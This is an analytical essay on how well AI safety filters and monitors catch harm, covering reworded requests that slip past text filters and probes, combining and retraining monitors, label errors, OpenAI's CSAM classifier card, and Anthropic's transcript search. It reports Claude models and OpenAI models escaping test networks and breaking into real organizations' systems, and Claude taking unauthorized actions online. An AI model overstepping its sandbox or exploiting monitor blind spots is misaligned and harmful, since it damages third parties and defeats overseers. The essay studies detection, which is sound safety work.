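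*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) found that written reasoning did not improve even the headline score. Na trained the same small Llama model on the same examples with and without the reasoning, and the average F1 was 81.35 with it and 81.42 without. A filter about a third of the size that writes no reasoning scored 82.90 and kept far more recall than the reasoning filter at a strict false positive rate. When the reasoning filter regenerated its reasoning, its majority verdict changed on only about 5% of inputs. For a filter that also reads images, *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reported changes on 2.5% of text inputs and 7.8% of image inputs.

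These findings are slightly at odds with the Apple traces, in which the score climbs steadily as the model reasons. But the averaged traces cover only harmless items that the model ended up flagging. Scores will tend to rise in any group selected for high final scores, so the traces probably overstate how often reasoning turns a right verdict into a wrong one. They are better evidence that reasoning makes the model more confident in its verdict.

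### Combining the two modes

As a remedy, Chegini and colleagues favour running both modes and averaging the two scores. Suppose a harmless message and a harmful one both score 0.99 after reasoning, but 0.35 and 0.80 without it. Their averages are 0.67 and 0.895, so a threshold can separate them again.

For the five general-purpose models, the average safety results were:

| Model | Accuracy: direct / reasoning / combined | Recall at 1%: direct / reasoning / combined |
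|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 54.5% / 65.8% / 67.2% | 21.7% / 3.5% / 20.0% |
| Llama 8B | 80.0% / 77.7% / 79.0% | 31.8% / 29.5% / 31.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 78.6% / 78.9% / 79.2% | 33.5% / 21.7% / 34.3% |
| Qwen 14B | 79.4% / 81.9% / 81.8% | 32.6% / 30.4% / 33.9% |
| Qwen 32B | 80.5% / 81.8% / 82.2% | 36.1% / 24.1% / 33.0% |

Combining the modes mostly keeps the accuracy of reasoning and avoids the loss of recall. It adds little recall beyond that of the direct answers, and an operator has to pay for all the reasoning. The gain was larger on the Covid-19 questions, where the combination reached 79.2%. Chegini and colleagues did not report a combined result for the fine-tuned filter, whose recall fell furthest.

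Asking the model to state its confidence works worse than using the probabilities of its answer words. When QwQ-32B stated its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, average recall at a 1% false positive rate was 15.5% with reasoning and 10.0% without, and on several test sets it was zero. The answer-word probabilities gave 16.8% with reasoning and 30.6% without. The two kinds of score ranked items in much the same order, but stated confidence takes only a few round values. If the highest-scoring 5% of harmless messages all get a 95, no threshold can flag exactly 1% of harmless messages.

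### Recall on requests the model would answer

Recall at a fixed false positive rate still counts every harmful request equally. Most filters, however, protect models that have their own safety training, so blocking a request prevents a harmful answer only when the model would not have refused it anyway.

Write a for the share of harmful requests that the model would answer. Then

overall recall = a × recall on answered requests + (1 − a) × recall on refused requests

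This has the same form as the formula for accuracy and causes the same problem. When a model is better at refusing, *a* is smaller, and the published recall depends less on the requests that matter most.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured the two recalls separately. Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public test sets and prepared three versions of each, with the same intent but different wording. Two language models, and two people who checked a sample, confirmed that the intent had not changed. Karne sent every version eight times to Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google, and counted a request as answered if at least one of the eight responses complied. A judge model labeled whether each response complied, and people checked a sample of its labels.

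The model answered 340 of the 647 requests in one wording, 71 in another and 12 in the third. Every monitor flagged the fewest requests in the wording that the model answered most often.

Karne tested four text filters, two probes on Gemma's activations, and Latent Guard, which compares a prompt's activations with the averages for known harmful and harmless prompts. To set the thresholds, Karne used 10,000 ordinary opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and let each monitor flag 1% of them. Recall in the two wordings with the most answers was:

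| Monitor | Refused (307 requests) | Answered (340) | Refused, second wording (576) | Answered, second wording (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 83% | 35% |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 91% | 69% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 89% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 78% | 39% |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 84% | 35% |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 97% | 68% |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 78% | 28% |

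Every monitor did better on the requests that the model refused than on those it answered. In the second wording, Llama Guard 3 had a recall of 77% across all 647 requests, but it caught only about 25 of the 71 that the model answered. So about 25 of its roughly 500 correct flags stopped a request that would otherwise have got through.

Separating refused requests from answered ones also changes which monitor looks best. In the first wording, the attention probe has the highest recall on refused requests but ranks fifth on answered ones. WildGuard has an AUROC of 0.96 there even though it misses more than half of the answered requests, because AUROC gives almost no weight to strict thresholds.

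The probes' results make sense if the model and its monitors react to the same features of a request. Karne found that the harmfulness signal in Gemma's activations was much weaker for requests it answered than for those it refused, and that the signal changed with the wording even though the intent stayed the same. A probe that reads those activations is likely to miss the harmful requests that the model misses. The signal inside Qwen3Guard changed similarly with wording.

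### How far the result can be trusted

Karne also checked whether the model had simply answered the milder requests, which the monitors could have been right to let pass. For 297 (86%) of the 344 requests that Gemma refused in one wording and answered in another, two automated graders both found at least one harmful answer. Two people read 200 of the answers and judged nearly all of them harmful. The gap also appeared in all eight categories of harm when Karne pooled the four text filters, although in 4 of the 32 combinations of filter and category the filter did slightly better on answered requests.

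The size of the gap depends on the model behind the filter. When Karne repeated the test with Qwen3-32B, which answered 482 requests in the first wording, Llama Guard 3 caught refused requests 3.4 times as often as answered ones, down from 6.4 times with Gemma. For gpt-oss-safeguard, the ratio in that wording was 1.0, or practically no gap. Recall on answered requests therefore depends on both the filter and the model, and a developer has to measure it again when either changes.

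Catching requests the model would refuse has some value, so Karne's claim that it "adds nothing" seems too strong. A flagged request can draw attention to a user who goes on to try something else, and a model that refused eight times might comply on the ninth. But recall on these requests shouldn't stand in for recall on requests the model would answer.

The 1% false positive rate also depends on which harmless messages are used to measure it. Karne set the thresholds again using a second collection of real conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M. The original thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of its harmless messages. Tightening them to flag only 1% raised the number of missed requests among the 344 from 177 to 258 for WildGuard, and from 245 to 330 for Qwen3Guard. Both sets of results are valid measurements of recall at a 1% false positive rate, so a report should name the harmless traffic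 it used.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which had the highest recall on answered requests in the first wording, reasons before it gives a verdict. Its scores show the same crowding that the Apple researchers found. Its 1% threshold was within a hundred-millionth of the maximum score, so numerical noise decided some verdicts. Verdicts on 17% to 25% of requests changed from one run to the next, so Karne had to take a majority vote of three runs.

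### Why a second monitor added little

If each monitor misses different requests, running two should catch more than running one. Karne tried all 21 pairs of the seven monitors and counted how many of the 344 requests both monitors in each pair missed.

| Arrangement | False positive rate | Requests missed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard alone | 1% | 153 |
| WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, each at its own 1% threshold | 1.8% | 108 |
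| gpt-oss-safeguard alone, with a looser threshold | 1.8% | 116 |
| The same pair, sharing a 1% budget | 1% | 163 |
| All seven monitors, sharing a 1% budget | 1% | 184 |

The pair with a 1.8% false-alarm rate catches only eight more requests than a single filter allowed the same rate, so the improvement is smaller than it first looks. When the total false-alarm rate was limited to 1%, pairs that flagged a request when either filter flagged it never beat gpt-oss-safeguard on its own.

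Overlapping misses are part of the reason. In 15 of the 21 pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent. But the limit on false alarms seems to matter more. WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard mostly flag different harmless messages, so their false alarms nearly add up, from 1% each to 1.8% together. Getting back to 1% requires stricter thresholds for both, which lowers their recall. At those thresholds, the pair would have missed 149 requests even if their errors were independent, hardly fewer than the 153 that the single filter missed. Overlap accounts for only the pair's remaining 14 misses.

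Averaging the two monitors' rankings worked better for this pair and cut the misses to 133 at 1%. This was the only one of the 21 pairs for which averaging beat the best single monitor. With averaging, a harmless message must score fairly high on both monitors to count as a false alarm. Operators can also review in stages, running a slower check only on what a faster one has flagged, as Anthropic did in its search of 481 million transcripts.

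### Retraining: 89% or 98%?

Training helped much more. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and kept 197 for testing, of which the model answered 105 in the first wording. The paper's abstract says that recall on answered requests rose from .24 to .89, but its introduction says .98. The two figures belong to different versions of the filter:

| Training data | Recall on answered requests | False positives, harmless requests reworded in the same way | False positives, harmless requests with alarming words | Recall on 24 unseen test sets |
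|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original filter) | 23.8% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44.2% |
| Harmful requests, original wording | 42.2% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46.1% |
| Harmful requests, all three wordings | 97.8% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64.0% |
| Harmful and harmless requests, all three wordings | 88.9% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55.3% |

In the training data for the version with 98% recall, one style of wording appeared only in harmful requests, so the model learned to treat the style itself as a sign of harm. It flagged 16.1% of harmless requests in that style. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings to the training data reduced this to 1.1%, but also lowered recall from 98% to 89%.

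Karne set all four thresholds to flag 1% of ordinary messages, so the 98% and 89% are both recall at a 1% false positive rate. The 16.1% had little effect on that overall rate because few ordinary messages use the style in question. A low overall false positive rate can hide a high one for a particular group of users, much as high overall recall can hide poor recall on a particular kind of harm.

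Even the 89% version flagged 9.4% of a set of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process, while the original filter flagged 0.4%. Another version, trained on more harmless examples of this kind and penalized for changing its scores on harmless text, flagged 4.8% and had a recall of 87.6%. Karne also tried the more obvious remedy of adding 1,350 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, taken from an existing test of over-refusal, but recall on the unseen test sets fell to 44.1%, which erased the entire gain there.

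### Does better prediction mean fewer harms?

Higher recall is useful only if somebody or something acts well on the flags. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, examined monitors that predict what an AI agent's next action will lead to. They compared agents that had no predictions, agents that could ask for a prediction and ignore it, and agents whose actions the monitor could block until they proposed something else. On office-style computer tasks, with both scores out of 100, the results were:

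| Agent | Safety: none / advice / blocking | Task completion: none / advice / blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 |

Blocking made all four agents safer here but used about six times as much text processing. Advice made two of them slightly less safe. In simulated household tasks, blocking raised the share of tasks completed safely from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini but lowered it for the other three agents.

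Zhao and colleagues checked the predictions against recorded runs and found that accuracy could be fairly high even when recall of risky actions was poor, because most actions were harmless. Several models' recall dropped sharply when they had to predict beyond the next action, even where accuracy held steady.

They then changed the information the monitor gave Qwen3.5-27B. In one test, they replaced the prediction with the real outcome of trying the action in a separate copy of the environment. The agent's safety score was 84.7, compared with 85.1 with ordinary predictions, which suggests that bad predictions were not the main problem. Knowing what one action does is apparently not enough when a later action causes the harm.

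Replacing the monitor's explanations with irrelevant text raised the safety score by 3.5 points and lowered task completion by 10.5. The monitor's original judgement of risk still decided what to block, which limits what this result shows. When the researchers also reversed that judgement, so that the monitor tended to block safe actions and allow risky ones, the safety score rose to 90.1 and task completion fell to 13.7. An agent that gets little done has few chances to break a rule, so a safety score means little without a measure of useful work.

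### Are many of the misses labelling errors?

All these recall figures depend on labels marking which items are harmful, and some of the labels are wrong. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an open safety filter for requests, reviewed 1,420 cases in which its own filter disagreed with the labels in English-language test sets. It judged the label wrong in 51.5% of cases, the filter wrong in 45.6%, and the rest ambiguous. It found wrong labels in 77% of the filter's apparent misses but only 3% of its apparent false alarms. One of the mislabelled misses was "Tell me a joke about men", which a test set counted as harmful.

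For the smaller of two HaloGuard models, correcting the labels cut the measured miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1% and the false positive rate from 4.3% to 3.2%. If label errors had the same effect in all evaluations, most published miss rates would be about three times the true rate.

There are good reasons to doubt that it does. The developers judged the labels against their own written policy, and under a stricter policy some of the "mislabelled" requests would count as harmful. They also reviewed only the cases where the filter and the labels disagreed. If a test set wrongly labels harmless jokes as harmful, the filter has probably flagged some of them, and those flags still count as correct. A full review would count them as false alarms, so the corrected false positive rate is probably too low. The developers' later review for *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a filter for model answers, had different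 results. Of 3,107 errors by an intermediate version, 66.6% were real, 19.4% involved a wrong label and 18.1% a disagreement about policy, with some errors in more than one group.

Labelling errors can't fully explain Karne's result either. Even if all 47 requests without a confirmed harmful answer were harmless, and gpt-oss-safeguard had let them all pass, it would still have missed 106 of the other 297. On the same assumptions, Llama Guard 3 would have missed 274 of the 297.

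### How mislabelled items use up a false-alarm budget

If 5% of the items labelled harmful are really harmless, a perfect filter will have a measured recall of 95%. Harmful items labelled safe can lower measured recall far more at a strict threshold, as the mislabelled lies did in the example for deception probes.

Take a test set with 1,000 items labelled harmful and 1,000 labelled safe. A false positive rate of 1% allows ten false alarms. If 20 of the items labelled safe are really harmful, even a perfect filter can flag only ten of them, so it catches only about half of the correctly labelled harmful items. In general, with M mislabelled items and M greater than 10, a perfect filter that ranks the harmful items among themselves at random has an expected recall of 11/(M + 1):

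| Harmful items labelled safe | Accuracy if the filter flags every harmful item | Measured recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 100% |
| 20 | 99.0% | 52% |
| 50 | 97.5% | 22% |
| 100 | 95.0% | 11% |

Occasional labelling errors barely affect accuracy, but measuring recall at a strict threshold requires much cleaner labels. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents another open filter, reviewed a sample of that filter's mistakes and found that some of the "false alarms" were requests about lethal methods or planned theft that the test sets had labelled safe.

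On HaloGuard's own figures, mislabelling would have a small effect at a 1% false positive limit. If 3% of its false alarms are harmful items mislabelled as safe, and its false positive rate is 4.3%, then about 0.13% of the items labelled safe are harmful ones that it flagged. These would account for about an eighth of the false positives allowed under a 1% limit, and would exceed a 0.1% limit.

Labelling errors might also explain part of the gap between the two modes in the Apple study. Both modes faced the same labels, but if reasoning makes a filter more certain about harmful text, it will also push harmful items labelled safe closer to the top of the ranking, where they lower measured recall the most. The HarmBench result is especially sensitive to these errors because the published rates imply that the test set has only about 330 answers labelled safe, so a 1% limit allows just three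 false alarms. A recall of zero means that at least four answers labelled safe scored at least as high as every harmful one. Reading the top-scoring "safe" answers would take a few minutes and would show whether the filter or the labels were wrong.

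## OpenAI's child abuse image classifier: published error rates and what they show

Most of the error rates so far come from tests on public data, but nobody can publish a test set of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) because possessing the images is a crime in most countries. The companies that make detection tools have also published very little about how often those tools fail. On 16 November, OpenAI (2026) released an image classifier to detect CSAM, along with a model card, which describes how developers built a model, what it is for and how well it performed. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), this was the first model card for a CSAM classifier. ROOST develops open-source safety tools and was a partner in the launch, so it isn't a disinterested source.

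### Stored images and live uploads

Online services find known abuse images by hash matching, which compares each upload with digital fingerprints of images that experts have verified. New images have no fingerprint on file, so services also use classifiers, which score how likely an image is to show abuse. OpenAI tested its classifier offline, on stored images, and online, on images that users had uploaded.

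According to *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026), the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) gave OpenAI controlled access to stored images from past cases. NCMEC is the US nonprofit that runs the CyberTipline for reports of abuse. A tester who knows the correct label of every image can count the misses and calculate recall. OpenAI's model card covers both photographs and AI-generated images, and breaks results down by estimated age, race and sex. ROOST notes that results were weaker for the youngest children and that OpenAI has not yet tested video.

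Past cases are a biased sample, though. An image gets into a case file because somebody found and reported it, so kinds of abuse that people and existing tools tend to overlook will be scarce in the test. Recall on images from case files may well be higher than on everything people upload.

Precision on stored images is a poor guide to precision on live traffic because, as the card also explains, abuse images are far rarer among real uploads. A tester can measure precision on live traffic directly by having trained reviewers judge a random sample of flagged uploads. If 20% of 400 sampled uploads are abuse, the margin of error is about four percentage points, however rare abuse is in the overall traffic.

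### Half the flags, the same number found

OpenAI's headline result comes from user uploads. OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abuse images, so a flagged image would be about twice as likely to contain abuse (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings*, 2026).

The last figure follows from the other two. If 52 flags contain as much abuse as 100 did before, precision rises by a factor of 1/0.52, or 1.92. With round numbers:

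| | Existing tool | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Images flagged | 1,000 | 500 |
| Abuse images among them | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless images among them | 900 | 400 |
| Precision | 10% | 20% |
| Abuse images missed, if uploads contain 125 | 25 | 25 |
| Abuse images missed, if uploads contain 1,000 | 900 | 900 |

The headline is equally true whether recall is 80% or 10%. In either case, reviewers have far fewer images to check, but the same number of abuse images get through as before. Reviewers still see the same 100 abuse images, so all the images they no longer check are harmless. This frees their time and means that strangers look at fewer innocent pictures.

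The figures imply that the existing tool's precision was at most about 52%, because the new classifier's precision can't exceed 100%. How impressive the improvement is also depends on what the existing tool was. OpenAI has said it screened uploads with a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, but the comparison may have involved a different tool.

Two classifiers can find the same number of images without finding the same ones. The new classifier could catch 20 images that the old one missed and miss 20 that the old one caught. A service that switched tools would then miss some images it used to detect.

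The card has a section on how OpenAI selected the version it launched, and Rodriguez and colleagues praise its detail on the trade-off between precision and recall. The headline comparison handles that trade-off fairly. An operator can halve any tool's flags by setting a stricter threshold, but the tool will usually find less abuse. A cut in flags therefore shows a better classifier only if it still finds as much abuse. The operator could instead loosen the new classifier's threshold until it flags 1,000 images again and finds more than 100 abusive ones. The better choice depends on whether the service is shorter of reviewers or more worried about missing abuse.

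### Why live recall is hard to measure

Reviewers can measure precision by checking only the flagged images, but to measure recall they also need to know how many abuse images the classifier missed. Suppose 10 million uploads include 125 abuse images and the classifier flags 100 of them. The 25 it misses make up about one in every 400,000 unflagged images. If reviewers check 10,000 unflagged images at random, they have about a 2.5% chance of finding any of the 25. If they find none, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the classifier missed at most about 3,000 abuse images, so its recall could be anywhere from about 3% to 100%.

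Reviewers can improve their odds of finding missed images by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where misses are more likely. But they would still rarely see an abuse image that the classifier had scored as almost certainly harmless. Hotline totals don't show how much the classifier misses either. ROOST points out that these totals reflect how much services detect and report, and can rise when the amount of abuse has not.

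OpenAI's published results partly get around the problem. The stored images give a recall figure, though for past cases, and the comparison on uploads gives the recall of one tool relative to another. When two tools screen the same uploads, the total number of abuse images is unknown but the same for both. If they find equal numbers of those images, they have equal recall, though the comparison doesn't show how high it is.

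Anthropic also reports one monitor's recall relative to another classifier. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude assessed each conversation just after responding. At a 1% false positive rate, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged. If that classifier found 80% of all harmful conversations, Claude's true recall could be between 62% and 82%, depending on how many of the remaining 20% it caught.

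The overlap between the images two tools find can give a rough estimate of true recall. Suppose a new classifier and an older tool each find 100 abuse images, with 80 images found by both. The classifier caught 80 of the older tool's 100, which suggests that its recall is 80% and that its 100 finds come from a total of 125 abuse images. This works only if the tools' misses are independent. Karne's text filters tended to miss the same requests, and if image classifiers behave similarly, the recall estimate will be too high.

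### Recall for different groups of children

The card's most striking result is a racial gap in detection. Rodriguez and colleagues report that, on the stored images, the main detection signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other reported groups. It therefore missed about 38.7% of the images tagged as showing Black children, roughly 2.5 to 4 times the miss rates of 9.7% to 15.5% for the other groups.

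An overall recall figure could easily have hidden this, because each group counts only in proportion to its share of the abuse images in the test. If recall on all other images is 87%, a value inside the reported range, the overall figures are:

| Share of abuse images tagged as Black | Overall recall, at 61.3% for this group | Overall recall, if the classifier missed every image in this group |
|---|---|---|
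| 1% | 86.7% | 86.1% |
| 5% | 85.7% | 82.7% |
| 10% | 84.4% | 78.3% |
| 20% | 81.9% | 69.6% |

If this group makes up 5% of positive cases, the whole gap lowers overall recall by 1.3 points, which a reader would probably attribute to noise. A classifier that caught nothing in this group would still have an overall recall above 82%.

A small group also makes the group's own figure uncertain. No sample of fewer than 31 images can produce 61.3%, since 19 out of 31 is the smallest fraction that rounds to it. The 95% interval narrows as the group grows:

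| Images in the group | 95% interval for a recall of 61.3% |
|---|---|
| 31 | 44% to 76% |
| 100 | 52% to 70% |
| 1,000 | 58% to 64% |

By the same reasoning, the group with 84.5% recall must have at least 58 images. Even if both groups were their minimum size, the interval for the 23-point gap would run from about 4 to 43 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

That calculation treats every image as independent, but images from past cases often aren't. One case may contain many pictures of the same child, in the same room, from the same camera, and a classifier that misses one is likely to miss the rest. If a group has 300 images, 20 each of 15 children, and results for the same child have a correlation of 0.5, those images are about as informative as 29 independent ones. A group's recall should therefore be reported with the number of children or cases as well as the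 number of images.

The race tags are estimates, which adds another source of error. Random tagging mistakes make the gap look smaller than it is. If a fifth of the images tagged as Black actually showed children from groups with 87% recall, the true recall for Black children would be about 55%. Mistakes that aren't random could exaggerate the gap, for example if poor lighting led to wrong tags and also made abuse harder to detect. Rodriguez and colleagues add that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance, which is what an image classifier responds to.

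To find the cause, OpenAI would also need each group's false positive rate. If all images of Black children get lower scores, including harmless ones, the classifier may still separate abuse from harmless images as well for this group as for others, and the shared threshold is too strict for it. If only the abuse images score lower, the classifier is worse at telling the two apart, and a looser threshold would recover the missing recall only by causing many false alarms. More training data might help in the second case.

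Rodriguez and colleagues think other companies' classifiers probably have similar biases, and cite earlier audits of content filters. Some disparity seems likely, but its direction is harder to predict. One of those audits, *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024), found that three filters for sexual or otherwise unsuitable images tended to make more mistakes on people with lighter skin, and wrongly flagged women more often than men. If the mistakes on lighter skin were also mostly false alarms, they would fit OpenAI's result, since a classifier that flags one group more readily has more false alarms and fewer misses for that group. Someone who looked only at recall would think that classifier worked better for the group it flags too often.

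### Three partners, three measures

Newsroom America also gives results from three companies that tried the classifier early. The percentages look comparable, but each is a share of something different:

| Partner | Result | Share of what | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| fal | 72% confirmed as new CSAM | high-confidence flags | precision at a strict threshold |
| invideo AI | one in four led to a ban | flagged cases | enforcement |
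| SafetyKit | 90% detected | cases with drawings or animations that sexualize children | recall for one kind of material |

A single service could report all three rates. If it had 80 abuse cases and the classifier raised 100 flags, 72 of them correct, precision would be 72% and recall 90%. If 25 of those flags led to bans, the ban rate would be one in four.

The 72% precision covers only flags with high scores, and would probably be lower if fal also reviewed the less certain ones. Precision also depends on how common abuse images are among the images fal screens, so another service shouldn't expect the same figure. The ban rate depends on a company's rules and how much evidence it requires before acting, so it would change if invideo AI rewrote its policy, even if the classifier's output stayed the same. SafetyKit's 90% detection rate should be reported with a false positive rate, because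 a classifier that flagged every drawing would detect 100%.

### Should companies publish their error rates?

Seven months before the release, François, Mitchell and colleagues argued in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (2026) that nobody could say how well child-safety algorithms work. Fewer than five commercial classifiers for new abuse images existed, and buyers often couldn't tell whether a tool had learned from real abuse images or combined a nudity detector with an age estimator. The two methods fail in different ways, and a combined tool can miss abuse if the child's face is out of view or there is no explicit nudity. Without error rates, François and colleagues wrote, safety teams set thresholds wrongly, assign reviewers poorly and sometimes abandon useful tools.

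They asked for results on photographs and AI-generated images, on stills and video, and by age, gender, skin tone and region. OpenAI's card provides much of this, but it uses race instead of skin tone and has no results for video. Rodriguez and colleagues, three of whom, including François, also wrote the April article, credit OpenAI for making the racial gap visible and expect it to investigate the cause and show improvement. François is also the founding president of ROOST, so the praise in their article and in ROOST's post is not independent.

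Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that fear of criticism and legal liability is a major obstacle to disclosure. A lawyer for a child whose images the classifier missed could use a published gap as evidence that the company knew about it. The first company to publish also looks worst. OpenAI now has a public figure of 61.3%, while its competitors, whose figures may be lower, have published none. François and colleagues call this a "tragedy of first movers", because no figures will appear if every company waits for another to publish first.

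Publishing a classifier's weaknesses might also help offenders avoid detection. François and colleagues reply that in computer security, secrecy is a poor main defence because attackers find weaknesses anyway, and several layers of protection are safer. The comparison is only partly convincing, because security researchers usually give a company time to fix a flaw before they publish it, whereas closing a gap in recall may take many months of new data and training. But a recall figure for a broad group gives an offender little help, and a safety team can use it to decide where to add human review. The argument for secrecy is stronger for fine detail about particular kinds of image, which a developer could share only with organizations it has vetted.

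François and colleagues say that a lack of information about how detection tools work and where they fail has halted several child-safety programmes in the EU. They propose that a trusted body such as NCMEC keep a secure set of verified images and run every developer's classifier on it, returning results by type of content and by group. Developers would never handle the images, and buyers could compare tools on the same cases. In its card, OpenAI also calls for shared, independent tests. Such a test would show whether 61.3% is unusually low, though it would still include only abuse that somebody had already found.

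## Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts: finding four incidents

In July 2026, Anthropic began checking whether its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The search grew from about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did, to about 481 million, and it found four incidents. OpenAI could measure its classifier's misses on images that somebody had already found, but Anthropic had no collection of known incidents when it began. The failure rate could therefore be higher than four in 481 million, depending on the search's recall, which is the share of actual incidents it found.

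### How the search grew

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company then began its review on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents, spread over 6 of 141,006 runs. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open, and Claude broke into the systems of three organizations.

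To disclose the incidents quickly, Anthropic used an AI agent to search the transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across the set in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. When they scanned it, they found a fourth incident, from January, so the first search had found at most three quarters of the incidents.

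Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, including all those from its red team (staff who attack its own systems to find weaknesses), many tests unrelated to security, and training runs. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and "no other cases of similar or worse severity".

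### How errors multiply across two stages

The first stage escalated 9.2 million of 481 million transcripts, or 1.9%. The four incidents involved seven runs, because one of them happened four times. If each run produced one transcript, the numbers are:

| | Transcripts | Per incident | Per run in an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole search | 481 million | 120 million | 69 million |
| Escalated to the second stage | 9.2 million | 2.3 million | 1.3 million |

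The first stage made the known incidents 52 times as common among the transcripts Claude had to review, but they were still extremely rare. If the second stage wrongly flagged 0.1% of what it read, people would have to check about 9,200 false alarms to find seven real cases. The false positive rate would have to be 0.001% to reduce the false alarms to about 92.

Both kinds of error multiply across stages, but with opposite effects. Write f₁ and f₂ for the two false positive rates and r₁ and r₂ for the two recalls, with f₂ and r₂ measured only on transcripts that the first stage escalates:

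overall false positive rate = f₁ × f₂

overall recall = r₁ × r₂

A 1.9% rate followed by a 0.1% rate gives 0.0019%, far lower than either stage could easily reach alone. Recall falls in the same way:

| First-stage recall | Second-stage recall | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 89% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |
| 50% | 90% | 45% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% |

The last row shows why the first stage matters. Claude never reads a transcript that the first stage rejects, so improving the second stage can't recover it. The first stage should therefore use little compute and escalate many transcripts. Anthropic's escalated 1.3 million for each run Anthropic was looking for.

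The second stage's recall has to be measured on escalated transcripts because the two stages may miss the same incidents. Suppose each stage catches 80 of 100 incidents when tested separately. The search finds 80 if both stages miss the same 20, but only 60 if they miss different ones. Shared misses do less harm here than with two text filters that can each raise a flag, because an incident has to pass both stages to be found.

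The search can also miss an incident because it doesn't include the transcript. If c is the share of incidents whose transcripts the search covers, overall recall is c × r₁ × r₂. The July search apparently missed the fourth incident for this reason, since Anthropic found it as soon as it scanned the missing set. The count of four also excludes some known cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions one that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests.

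The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a much larger gap in coverage, which Anthropic disclosed in its August Risk Report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges. The classifiers' recall on this traffic was therefore zero. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so finding harmful exchanges later required going back to the raw transcripts.

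### What finding no further cases proves

If the four incidents were a random sample of all the incidents in the 481 million transcripts, the wide search would recover all four with probability r⁴, where r is its recall. That probability is 5% when r is 0.47, so the 95% lower bound on recall is only about 47%. A search that misses one incident in five would still recover all four 41% of the time.

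The bound rises slowly with the number of known cases:

| Known cases, all recovered | 95% lower bound on recall |
|---|---|
| 4 | 47% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

Counting the seven runs instead of the four incidents would raise the bound to 65%. But four of those runs were attacks on the same target in the same exercise, so they are hardly separate tests.

The four incidents were also not a random sample. Earlier searches had already found them, so they are probably easier to find than the average incident. Anthropic also knew about them when it designed the wide search, and would presumably have changed the first stage if it had rejected any of them. All four came from exercises built by the same outside partner, and all four involved a misconfiguration that left internet access open, so recovering them may be closer to one successful test than to four.

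The absence of new cases supports Anthropic's conclusion better. If there were one more incident, as easy to find as the known four, the probability of finding those four and missing the fifth would be r⁴(1 − r), where r is the chance of finding each incident. This is at most 8%, whatever r is. With two more incidents, the probability of finding only the known four is at most 2%. So the search is fairly good evidence that few other incidents *of the same kind* exist. It is much weaker evidence about incidents that leave different traces. For example, if a model reached outside systems through an internal relay, its transcript might contain only private addresses, and the first stage could reject it.

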